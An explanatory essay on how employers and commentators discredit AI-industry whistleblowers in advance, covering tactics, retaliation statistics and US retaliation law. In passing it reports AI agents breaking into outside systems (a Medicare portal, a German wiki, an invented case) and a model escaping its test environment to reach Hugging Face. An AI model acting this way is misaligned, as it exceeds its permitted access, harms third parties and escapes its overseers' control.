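# Protecting insiders who expose AI misuse from being discredited in advance

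## What it means to discredit an insider in advance

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger. In artificial intelligence, insiders are mostly engineers and researchers at the companies that build large AI models, and staff at the government agencies that use them. Often only they know that a company released a system it had reason to think unsafe, or that a program made a decision that an official signed. Their reports do little good unless the people who receive them believe them. An employer, or anyone else with a stake in the matter, can lead those people to doubt the insider before the report arrives.

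An *insider* is a current or former employee, contractor or official with first-hand knowledge of the conduct reported. Insiders become *whistleblowers* when they report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, such as its head of security or a regulator.

A *protected disclosure* is, more narrowly, a report that a particular law shields from retaliation because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's belief. Each condition excludes some people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the US Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, while the laws for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Californian law protects a report to the government, to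 law enforcement or within the company, but not one to the press or a private group, according to Charlie Bullock of the legal organisation LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). The usual test for the reporter's belief is whether it was reasonable, so a whistleblower who turns out to be mistaken can still be protected. Saying "she is not a whistleblower" can therefore be correct under a particular statute but quite misleading about what she did.

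*Retaliation* is harming someone because they reported or were thought to be about to. *Preemptive discrediting* is damaging an insider's credibility before their report is heard, so that the audience disbelieves or ignores it. An employer who spreads a rumour to punish an insider for reporting can do both. A commentator who never employed the insider can also discredit them, but retaliation laws mostly deal with employers.

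### Two invented cases

Both of these cases are invented.

In Case A, an engineer at a privately held AI company reads the logs of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. She finds that during a routine research job, the agent broke into another organisation's computer system and copied files. Six weeks later, nobody has told the victim. Her manager says that the security team is still working out what the agent took, and that early notice could draw attention to a security flaw that hasn't been fixed. She holds shares that vest next year, and her colleagues remember that in the spring she argued for slower releases.

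In Case B, an analyst works at a government agency that decides disability benefit claims. A named official signs every refusal. While studying processing times, the analyst sees that a model produces the decisions and that the officials sign them in batches, spending a few seconds on each letter and almost never changing a decision. The agency tells claimants that an official decided. This is *concealment of an AI's role*, which means presenting a decision or act as human, or hiding that an AI system caused or shaped it. The analyst's supervisors answer that the model only recommends and that the officials are free to disagree. Last year he lost a promotion to one of those officials.

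Real incidents resemble Case A. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government learned of it only in September.

### The target is the audience's belief

Discrediting an insider makes other people less likely to believe her, whereas dismissal takes away her salary and her access to the building. The engineer in Case A could keep her job and her shares and still find that a regulator never calls back, because someone at her company has mentioned that she is having a difficult year. A company can also dismiss her without damaging her credibility, and the dismissal can even improve it.

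In probability terms, a listener starts with some odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by a ratio when someone reports it. The ratio is how much likelier that person is to make the report if the claim is true than if it is false. To use made-up numbers, suppose an official starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the break-in in Case A happened. If he thinks an engineer of her standing is 18 times likelier to report a break-in that happened than one that did not, his odds rise to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. But if somebody has already told him that she opposes every release and would have found something to complain about anyway, the ratio might drop to 1.5. His odds would then be only 1 to 6, or about 14 per cent, even though nobody has denied the break-in. At a ratio of 1, her report would not change his odds at all, and the company would never have to discuss what its agent did.

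A server log is much less vulnerable to personal attacks, since its weight depends far less on the character of whoever hands it over. A whistleblower writes from experience in The Conversation that organisations may struggle to refute documents but can more easily destroy a reputation. The journal article *Overcoming stigma* describes a contest between the witness's credibility and the organisation's, in which attacking the witness's reputation appears to be one of the organisation's main defences.

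An attack on an insider's character is stronger when it comes with a finding that rejects her allegation. Retraction Watch's interview *How institutions gaslight whistleblowers* (2018) describes a "dual conclusion" in research misconduct cases, in which the institution finds no evidence of the alleged misconduct and an "unstable, underperforming employee". The first conclusion suggests that something is wrong with the person who reported the misconduct, and doubts about her then give people less reason to look again. The interviewee treats the pairing, together with certain signs of distress in the whistleblower, as the mark of gaslighting, but concedes that the idea needs empirical testing. It does, because some reports are wrong and some employees do perform badly, so an honest inquiry could reach both conclusions. The pairing is still a good reason to ask who ran the inquiry and what they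 looked at.

Whether an attack comes "in advance" depends on the listener. A whistleblower usually has several audiences, who hear the report weeks or years apart. An attack made after newspapers have run the story can still reach a regulator, a legislator or a juror before the evidence does.

### Who does it, and who has to judge

The largest recent example came mostly from people other than the insider's employer. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned in a thread of posts saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) puts the thread's views at 173 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An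 Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to the philanthropic movement that has paid for some of the work on AI safety. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The administration's objection is that this view of AI would leave the United States behind China, according to Scribner (2026), who collected these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Michael and the department were attacking a whole movement, which is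 arguably the purer form of preemptive discrediting, because anyone who accepts the charge has a reason to ignore the next insider with ties to that movement before the insider has said anything.

Investors and commentators joined in. Johnston gathered more than 10,000 posts, sorted them into nine lines of attack and found that each one spiked straight after the resignation. The accounts pushing them included the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups linked to the AI industry. Other accounts had no known industry ties, and a few on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype. Johnston takes a side, though he grants that the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scepticism. He also searched for the attacks by keyword. His data are decent evidence of who joined in and when, but they don't measure how many readers came to doubt Coxon.

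Hostile scrutiny is not always discrediting. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological network before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that his resignation was part of a media strategy. Goertzel also called Coxon "the real thing technically" and his fears heartfelt. If the history is right, readers were entitled to know it, because it corrects the popular story of a programmer who quit after one fresh look at his work. But it has no bearing on whether Anthropic had a plan. Scrutiny becomes discrediting roughly when critics use an insider's biography as a substitute for answering the insider's claims.

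The people who must judge an insider differ greatly in how much evidence they can get. A manager can open the logs, but may be the person the report accuses. A regulator can sometimes demand the logs, and a court can compel testimony under oath, though usually long after the event. A journalist can look for a second source. The public has little to go on except how the insider comes across. People who can get less of the evidence have to rely more on the insider's reputation, so there is more to gain by attacking it.

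Legislators are often near the weak end of that range. Within three days of Coxon's resignation, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Coxon was due before the New York City Council on 5 October and that its speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. Sacks's suggestion was nearly three weeks old by then, so any council member who followed the news could have seen it before the hearing.

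### Why AI cases are harder

Unlike an accountant who reports false invoices, an engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often can't name a law being broken. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a real event in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. In their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this gap in legal protection. The gap also hurts an insider's credibility, because a warning that cites no rule is a judgement about risk, which a critic can call alarmist without refuting anything.

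Case A is easier in this respect because breaking into computers is a crime in most countries. Lawyers could still argue over how a law written for human intruders applies to an agent that nobody told to break in. Case B may depend on whether any law required a human to decide.

The proof is in logs, internal test results and model files that the insider has usually promised not to share. If the engineer shares it, her employer can accuse her of mishandling confidential information, but without it she has only her word. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for being outspoken about safety. Bullock declined to take a firm view because he did not know what they had shared or with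 whom. That was a careful response, but it also suits whoever holds the facts.

At present, companies hold this information. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had. Companies do have sound reasons for secrecy. An account of how an agent got into a system also shows others how to get in, and details of a company's infrastructure are useful to thieves.

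An insider who has signed a *non-disparagement agreement* may be unable to answer an attack without breaking the contract. This contract term forbids criticism of the employer and is often a condition of severance pay or equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong agreement in 2024 with nearly $2 million of vested equity at stake, and the company backed down after press coverage.

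Few people can check the evidence even when they have it. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and offered supporting evidence. Information Age reports that the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, and that the agency's security staff needed five days from its arrival to confirm that the flaw existed. A tip from one unnamed engineer would probably have fared worse than this report from the developer itself. The developer may also be slow to find out. OpenAI's security team had documented the June breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs, so a manager who says in July that he knows of no break-in may be telling the truth.

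Outside experts get limited access. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, six days of access. Most other people qualified to check an insider's claim work for the same company, a competitor or a safety group. A determined critic can dismiss the first as loyal, the second as self-interested and the third as ideological.

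An insider's account is also harder to check when the company is privately held. Companies with publicly traded shares must publish audited accounts and describe their main risks, and outsiders can compare those statements with what an insider says. Many AI developers are or were privately held. Anthropic had not yet gone public in early October 2026, when Senator Bernie Moreno accused its chief executive of an "alarmist approach", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects people who report corporate fraud, but it too applies mainly to public companies.

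A government agency keeps far more of its business on the record, but this may hurt the analyst in Case B rather than help him. Every letter in the file has a human signature, so a journalist who checks the analyst's story against the documents will find thousands that contradict it.

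## Recognising the tactics and how common they are

An attack on an insider's credibility usually starts small. Brian Martin, a former president of the support group Whistleblowers Australia, describes one case in *Gaslighting whistleblowers* (2025). Helen, who worked in a large government department, told her boss about suspicious financial irregularities. The boss called her work substandard and asked about trouble at home. Colleagues began to avoid her and whisper. Helen started to doubt her competence, and then the boss told her to see a psychiatrist. Martin adds that this happens to some whistleblowers but certainly not all.

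Other people who work with whistleblowers list much the same tactics. *Whistleblower Mental Health* (Garrick, 2025) describes a checklist for measuring nine of them, including shunning, devaluing and counter-accusing. A handbook by Devine and Maassarani has headings such as "Isolate Them" and "Set Them Up for Failure". Nearly everything on these lists also happens in well-run workplaces, so one item alone proves little. The lists are more useful for deciding what to record and when to start.

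### Lost meetings and bad reviews

Exclusion tends to come early because it needs no paperwork. In Case A, the security team might move its discussion of the break-in to a channel that the engineer can't open. In *Target*, a chapter on whistleblowers, Martin mentions meetings that nobody tells the employee about, routine privileges withdrawn and rosters changed, which he thinks are very hard to document. Retraction Watch explains that petty acts work so well because anyone who objects to one seems to be making a fuss about nothing. In one of its examples, a supervisor took away a whistleblower's office keys and the medals and flag that marked her 20 years of military service.

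A transfer can serve the same purpose. *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (Terracol, 2026) describes a teacher in Rwanda who reported unauthorised school fees. The authorities acted on his complaint, and he was then transferred to a post far from home.

Cutting an insider off from information damages her credibility later. An engineer who has missed six weeks of meetings no longer knows what her company has found out about the break-in, and her manager can truthfully say that she doesn't have the full picture. Insiders are worth hearing mostly because of their first-hand knowledge, and the employer controls how much of it they get. The early sign is a change of access, such as a lost permission or meeting invitations that stop arriving. Computer systems often record when this happens. Security teams do have good reason to limit an open incident to a few people, so the change means more if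 colleagues in the same role kept their access.

A bad performance review creates a written record that outsiders tend to treat as neutral. A regulator who reads that the engineer "fails to meet expectations" may conclude that she is careless and has a grudge. The analyst in Case B has already lost a promotion to one of the officials he would be accusing, so a single poor appraisal would make him look both careless and resentful.

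The sign to look for is criticism that departs from earlier reviews, especially if it lacks dates or examples and closer supervision follows. The sociologist Joyce Rothschild told Joshi (2005) in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* that whistleblowing tends to be more common among high performers, which would make a sudden drop in ratings more suspicious. But work can really get worse, since an employee who sleeps badly and spends her evenings copying log entries may well start missing deadlines.

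Some evidence suggests that reputation decides who gets heard. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked at the stock analysts who had first exposed frauds at large US companies. Half of them held the top rank in an annual magazine poll of investors, compared with about 10 per cent of the other analysts covering the same firms. The economists suggest that whistleblowers may be believed only if they already have credibility. However, the best analysts may just be better at finding fraud, and the sample was small.

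A good record doesn't reliably protect an insider, though. In *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982) surveyed people who had filed complaints of employment discrimination and found that organisations were more likely to retaliate against those they valued for their age, experience or education. A later survey at a US military base, *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, suggests the opposite for men, since those with little power suffered more retaliation. Rank did not protect women, according to INFORMS, the society that published the survey. I can only guess at how to reconcile these findings, because discrimination complainants and the staff of one base are very different groups.

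### Investigating the reporter

Mick Skrijel, a fisherman in South Australia, told police and politicians in 1978 about what he believed were drug drops off the coast. Years later he picketed the National Crime Authority for failing to act, and the authority investigated him instead. A raid on his property found explosives and marijuana, and he spent five months in prison. The Supreme Court of Victoria later quashed the conviction, finding that someone could have planted both. Martin, who recounts the case, notes that the drug trade stopped getting attention in the process.

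Few AI engineers will face a police raid, but some could face a milder investigation. Investigators might ask the engineer in Case A how she came to open the logs, whom she has told and whether she copied anything. She would then be a suspect, and a careful official might put off meeting her until the company had cleared her. Even a sympathetic inquiry can draw attention away from the wrongdoing that was reported. In 1973 Bill Toomer, a quarantine inspector in Western Australia, asked for a rat-infested ship to be fumigated, and he was soon fined, demoted and transferred. Three decades of inquiries followed, and Martin thinks the attention to Toomer's treatment distracted people from corruption in quarantine inspections.

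The early sign is what the investigators ask for. If they copy the insider's laptop before anyone has preserved the agent's logs, they are investigating her and not the break-in she reported. A company that fears a leak of model files has to look into it, but it can investigate the break-in at the same time. An insider should therefore ask in writing who is handling the original report.

### Questions about mental health

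Questioning an insider's sanity casts doubt on everything she says, including anything she says later. It can also sound kind, because a manager who tells a journalist that he is worried about a colleague seems to be protecting her, and the journalist can hardly ask for proof.

Referral to a psychiatrist is the official form of this tactic. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, a review of published research, lists it with demotion and reprimand among reprisals against health workers who reported misconduct. Martin writes that employers still use referral to humiliate people and as a pretext for getting rid of them. Jean Lennane, a psychiatrist, saw some of the people whom employers had referred and told several of them that they were whistleblowers and weren't crazy. She had lost her own government job after speaking out about cuts to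 mental health services.

Whistleblowers' distress is often real. In Rothschild's study, 84 per cent of whistleblowers said they had suffered severe depression or anxiety. An employer can therefore treat someone badly, wait for the symptoms and then use them to discredit her. *The mental health effects of whistleblowing*, a 2024 paper strongly sympathetic to whistleblowers, still calls for research into the causal chain between retaliation and psychological harm. Some people were surely unwell before they reported anything, but they can still be right about what they saw. An insider who later sues for psychological injury also has to prove that she has the condition her employer has been hinting at.

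Women may be easier targets, because an employer could exploit the stereotype that women are irrational. Martin draws on the sociologist Paige Sweet, who interviewed dozens of American women who had survived domestic abuse and found that abusers used this stereotype against them. Her interviews were not about workplaces, and Martin points out that many whistleblowers are men.

An early sign is a question about home life in the same conversation as a complaint about work, as happened to Helen. A good manager may also ask about home life. It is more worrying if the employer chooses the doctor and wants to see the medical report, or if people who have no part in looking after her are told about the concern.

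### Rumours and public accusations

Rumours harm an insider by reaching the people who could back her up. A journalist who wants a second source for her story will probably ring her colleagues, and if they have heard that she is unstable or about to be fired, they may say so or not ring back. Martin describes malicious talk about whistleblowers' work, private behaviour and mental state. He also observes that colleagues keep away because they fear becoming targets themselves, so an insider can lose her witnesses even if nobody has spoken against her. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) suggests that supervisors may hear a report as an attack on their own ability and integrity, so hurt pride may be enough to make them try to discredit her.

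The signs that an insider is being discredited are usually second-hand. A friend repeats a phrase that sounds like a manager's, or several people go quiet in the same week. In the military-base survey, whistleblowers with less support from others suffered more retaliation, whether they were men or women. Allies may protect people from retaliation, but retaliation may equally drive allies away, and it is hard to tell which from a survey taken at one moment.

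Companies can also direct hints straight at the outside audience. When *Fortune* was preparing its first critical article on Enron, the company's chief executive called the reporter unethical for not doing more research, and three executives flew to New York to convince her editors that she was wrong. Enron's chairman phoned the managing editor to complain that the magazine was relying on a source who stood to profit if the share price fell. The complaint might have been accurate, but Enron's accounts were still false. Dyck and colleagues take the episode from the *New York Times*.

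A public accusation usually comes last, when the story is already out or about to be. It can be vague, as when OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. Readers can't check a charge like that, and they tend to imagine the details. Employers often can't say more because of privacy duties or pending lawsuits. There are few early signs by this stage, though an insider might notice the press office answering a question about safety with a remark about her conduct.

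A precise accusation is riskier for the employer. *When whistleblower retaliation backfires* (Kenny and Gaffney, 2025) describes the case of Chris Smalls, who supervised more than 60 people at an Amazon warehouse in New York. In March 2020 he and his colleagues complained repeatedly that the company was not protecting them from COVID-19. On 28 March Amazon sent him home to quarantine, making him only the third person in a workforce of 5,000 to be sent home for this reason. Two days later he led a walkout, and Amazon fired him within about two hours, saying he had broken quarantine by coming back. Smalls could answer with dates, because the company had ordered him home almost three weeks after the exposure it cited.

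Two senior executives then posted nearly identical accusations about an hour apart. On 2 April the press obtained notes by Amazon's general counsel from a meeting that Jeff Bezos, the chief executive, had attended. In them, the general counsel proposed arguing first that Smalls's conduct was "immoral, unacceptable, and arguably illegal", and turning to worker safety only afterwards. The general counsel also called Smalls "not smart, or articulate" and recommended making him the face of the whole union movement. Smalls, who is Black, and many others took the description as a racial slur. Smalls has said that he promised reporters 200 protesters while knowing there would be fewer, which is a fair criticism of him but had no bearing on whether the warehouse had enough masks.

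### When an attack backfires

Kenny and Gaffney use a model to explain what happened to Amazon, which Martin developed from studies of nonviolent protest. According to the model, powerful groups that do something unjust try to limit the outrage in five ways (International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016): they cover up the act, devalue the target, reinterpret what happened, use official channels to give an appearance of justice, and intimidate or reward the people involved. Discrediting is mainly devaluation, but the other methods support it. For example, an inquiry into the reporter uses an official channel, and a settlement with a confidentiality clause rewards the reporter for silence, which helps cover up the act.

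An attack backfires if people see it as unjust and news of it reaches an audience that cares. This happened to General Motors after Ralph Nader, a critic rather than an employee, published a book on car safety in 1965. The company had him investigated, apparently looking for something discreditable. When this came out, Senate hearings followed and the book became a bestseller. One investigator turned out to have taped conversations that showed the company's interest in discrediting him. The president of General Motors apologised publicly, which Martin counts as the one thing the company did right.

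In both cases somebody had proof that the smear was planned. Amazon's notes went by mistake to about a thousand colleagues, and the detective had made his tapes in secret. Most insiders have no such proof. Andrew Wilkie, an Australian intelligence analyst who resigned a week before the 2003 invasion of Iraq to dispute the case for war, withstood the attacks on him without it. He went to a well-known journalist first, spoke calmly and kept to his subject. Martin thinks Wilkie's conservative background made the insults from government politicians hard to believe. Journalists exposed the insults, which then backfired on the politicians. It also helped that the country was arguing about the war that week.

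The model is a persuasive account of what went wrong for Amazon and General Motors, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Kenny and Gaffney picked the Smalls case because it had backfired so publicly, and they worked from press coverage and two interviews with him. According to the model, most injustices by powerful groups do not backfire, because the five methods generally work. Backfire also does not help everyone equally. Nader did not work for General Motors, and the publicity launched his career as a consumer advocate, but Smalls lost his job and Wilkie gave up his.

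### How often it happens

The most alarming figures come from people who were already in trouble. Rothschild told Joshi that she found the sample for her 1999 study with Terance Miethe through a support service for whistleblowers. A magazine printed the service's telephone number in the early 1990s, nearly 1,000 people called, and the man who ran the service shared their numbers. The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. Of the whistleblowers who had reported inside their organisation, 69 per cent had lost their jobs or had to resign or retire, compared with 84 per cent of those who had reported outside it.

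The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for technology staff, reports that 64 per cent of whistleblowers received bad performance evaluations, 68 per cent were supervised more closely and 69 per cent were criticised by colleagues. It credits a law journal, but its figure for job loss is also 69 per cent, so these numbers may well come from Rothschild's callers too. They shouldn't count as a second study until somebody has checked their source.

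Dyck and colleagues used lawsuits to identify 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, leaving out suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for under $3 million. They read about 800 news articles on each fraud and found that employees had exposed 27 of them. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. This often-quoted figure rests on very few cases. The paper gives the share of employees who stayed anonymous as 37 per cent in one place and 45 per cent in another. If the lower figure is right, 17 employees were named, and 82 per cent of them is 14 people.

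Surveys that don't begin with known victims mostly find less retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, which CFA Institute cites, 22 per cent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. Kenny and Gaffney cite a rate of one in five. In the military-base survey, which drew 3,288 replies, only 15 per cent of the staff who reported retaliation mentioned a poor appraisal, and 14 per cent mentioned tighter scrutiny. But the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2023 global survey, as quoted by Likelier, put the retaliation rate at 46 per cent of people who had reported misconduct, the same as in 2020. The 2011 figure covers only the US, so the two figures don't show that retaliation has risen.

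Much of the gap is probably due to selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 100 of them lose their jobs. Twenty of those 100 call a support line, but only nine of the other 900 do. People who lost their jobs then make up 20 of the 29 callers, or 69 per cent. A true rate of 10 per cent could therefore produce Rothschild's figure. Nobody knows whether the true rate was that low, but her sample can't rule it out.

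Selection can also make surveys understate retaliation. A survey of current staff misses anyone the employer has already dismissed, and those are the worst cases. Dyck and colleagues argue that their own sample understates the harm to whistleblowers, because people who expected to suffer most would have stayed silent or anonymous. The studies also define retaliation differently. A workforce survey can include a few weeks of cold treatment, whereas Rothschild counted lost jobs. An official should therefore find an insider's complaint of reprisals quite believable, but a manager who says that most people who report problems at his company come to no harm may also be right. None of these samples came from AI companies.

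### Before the report or after it

Almost none of this evidence separates harm done before a disclosure from harm done after it. This is partly because researchers commonly define retaliation as a direct response to whistleblowing, a definition Kenny and Gaffney quote. That definition excludes a smear that stops an insider from reporting at all. Such a smear may also leave no whistleblower to interview and no fraud recorded in the database, so researchers are least likely to find the most successful cases of preemptive discrediting.

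In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 29 per cent of the named employees had sued for wrongful dismissal. The economists could not tell whether the company had fired these employees for reporting internally or whether they had gone public in revenge for being fired, which is the explanation an employer will naturally prefer.

The Smalls case comes closest to a dated record. Smalls complained inside the company, Amazon sent him home to quarantine, he went public with a walkout, and Amazon then dismissed him and planned an attack on his character. The quarantine order came before the walkout, so it wasn't a response to anything he had said publicly, though it may have had an innocent reason. Many of Rothschild's internal whistleblowers were probably in a similar position. Any who later went to a regulator or a newspaper would have done so after their employer had already got rid of them.

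## Judging whether a firing was retaliation

An employer that fires an insider nearly always gives a reason, and sometimes the reason is true. Whistleblowers do break rules, often ones about confidential information. US retaliation laws therefore require a claim to meet all four of these conditions: the employee made a protected report, the employer knew of or suspected it, the employee suffered some harm, and the report helped cause that harm.

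### The four parts, applied to Case A

Suppose the engineer in Case A writes to her company's head of security. She says that the agent's break-in was probably a crime and that the company should tell the victim. Five weeks later the company fires her for copying log files to her own laptop.

Her message probably counts as a protected report in California, because she sent it to someone inside the company with the authority to investigate and it described what she reasonably believed was a violation of the law. Her case would be weaker if she had written only that releasing the agent was reckless because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. California law also protects people whose job includes reporting problems, which matters in AI companies because finding faults in models is a safety researcher's ordinary work.

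She must then show that the company knew about the message or suspected her of sending it. The Labor Department's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints say "knew or suspected", so leaving her name off the message wouldn't defeat her claim if managers had guessed who wrote it. The personnel officer who signed the dismissal may not have known about the message. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about an army reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can still be liable if a hostile supervisor set out to get the employee fired and his actions led to the dismissal.

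Dismissal is clearly a harm, but many tactics that damage an insider's credibility are harder to classify. The Supreme Court's test for retaliation over discrimination complaints, from *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), is whether the employer's act might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. A month's suspension without pay meets that test, but a cancelled meeting or a snub from colleagues probably doesn't.

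Most cases depend on whether the employee was fired because she reported misuse. The company will say that it fires anyone who copies logs, and she will say that nobody cared about the logs until she wrote to the head of security. Both may be partly right, so the result can depend on what each side has to prove.

### Who has to prove what

Courts handle many retaliation claims with a method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a race discrimination case. The employee first shows enough to raise a suspicion, typically that the employer knew about her report and that she was harmed soon afterwards. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for its action and some evidence for it, but doesn't have to persuade anyone that the reason is true. The employee must then prove that this reason is a *pretext* and that the real reason was her report. Under the main federal law against job discrimination,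 she must also show that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. She has the burden of persuasion throughout, even though the employer holds most of the documents.

Other laws use a *contributing-factor test*, under which the employee only has to show that the report played some part in the harm. The employer then loses unless it proves by *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have done the same thing without the report. That standard is higher than "more likely than not", and courts often explain it as "highly probable". Sarbanes-Oxley uses this test, and so does California's general whistleblower law, as the state's supreme court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022).

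Suppose a jury decides that the engineer's message played some part in her dismissal, but that there is a 60 per cent chance the company would have fired her anyway for copying the logs. If she has to prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't sent the message, she loses, because the chance of that is only 40 per cent. Under the contributing-factor test she wins, because 60 per cent is well short of "highly probable". Courts don't put a number on that phrase, but at 95 per cent the company would surely win under either rule.

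Employers can fairly object that, under this rule, the company in the example has to pay even though it would probably have fired the engineer anyway. An underperforming employee who expects to be fired could also send a complaint to gain some protection. The main argument for the rule is that the employer knows why it fired the engineer and how it has treated other people who copied logs, so it can produce that evidence far more easily than she can. A company that enforces its rules evenly should have the records to prove it.

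Sometimes misconduct and a report both contribute to a firing. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The blog post *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* quotes him as saying the company told him that it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of a memo he had written about security. If the law protected that memo and a court believed him, he would have a good case under either rule, because he would have kept his job without the memo. The blog's writer had seen no denial from OpenAI, but the lack of a denial falls far short of proving his account.

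US government employees can satisfy their own contributing-factor test by showing only that the official responsible knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection. When courts decide whether the agency has answered the claim with clear and convincing evidence, they usually follow *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999) and look at how strong the agency's evidence for the discipline was, how much motive its officials had to retaliate, and how it treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers. An agency that disciplined the analyst in Case B for taking home a spreadsheet of processing times would need good answers on all three.

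### Murray v. UBS

The leading case on the contributing-factor test concerns Trevor Murray, an analyst who wrote research reports on commercial mortgage bonds for UBS. Federal rules required him to certify that the reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant the reports in their favour. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a strong performance review, then recommended eliminating his job. UBS fired him in February 2012, saying this was part of a round of job cuts. In 2017 a jury found for Murray under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the judge awarded him about $900,000.

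The Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, in *Murray v. UBS Securities*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even if it bears them no ill will. A manager who removes a whistleblower from his post, sincerely believing he would be happier elsewhere, has still acted on the report. The same reasoning would apply if the message that the engineer in Case A sent to the head of security convinced a manager that she was "not a team player".

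Although Murray had won in the Supreme Court on the legal rule, the Second Circuit vacated his verdict again in February 2025, by two votes to one, and ordered a new trial. This was thirteen years after UBS fired him. The trial judge had told the jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. The majority thought this too loose, since a report might tend to affect decisions of that kind without having affected this one. The report must actually have played a part in the firing, though the part can be small.

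### Signs of pretext

Few employers write down that they are firing someone for reporting a problem, so courts usually have to infer it. Timing is the most common evidence. Murray's supervisor gave him a strong review and within weeks recommended dropping him. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court found that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. The court in *Breeden* also held that an employer may go ahead with something it was already planning. A draft dismissal letter dated a week before the engineer's message would therefore seriously weaken her case.

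A change in the employer's explanation is also suspicious. If the company tells the engineer that it has abolished her post and later tells a court that she stole logs, at least one of the explanations is incomplete. An account that gets fuller over time without contradicting itself shows nothing improper, because lawyers often advise a company to say very little at first. A jury may infer retaliation from a plainly false reason, but the false reason doesn't prove it, because an employer can also lie to hide something unrelated, such as a manager's wish to give the job to a friend.

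When a company investigates an employee after her report, it helps to know what prompted the investigation and whether it covered anyone else. Most people who work with confidential documents have broken some minor rule about them, so a close search of one person's laptop will probably find a breach. If the company was already auditing everyone's laptops, the breach is much stronger evidence that the firing wasn't retaliation. It also matters legally when the company found the breach. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper learned only after dismissing an employee that she had copied confidential papers. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper could not have fired her for something it did not yet know. But the court also held that such a discovery will usually rule out reinstatement, so an insider who copies files may win her case but be denied much of what she sued for.

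### What a comparison can show

Selective enforcement, where an employer applies a rule to one person and ignores everyone else who breaks it, is often the most persuasive sign of pretext, but it is easy to misread. Suppose 40 employees of one company broke the same rule last year by keeping work documents on a private device. Eight had criticised the company's safety record in writing. The company fired five of those eight (62.5 per cent) and four of the other 32 (12.5 per cent).

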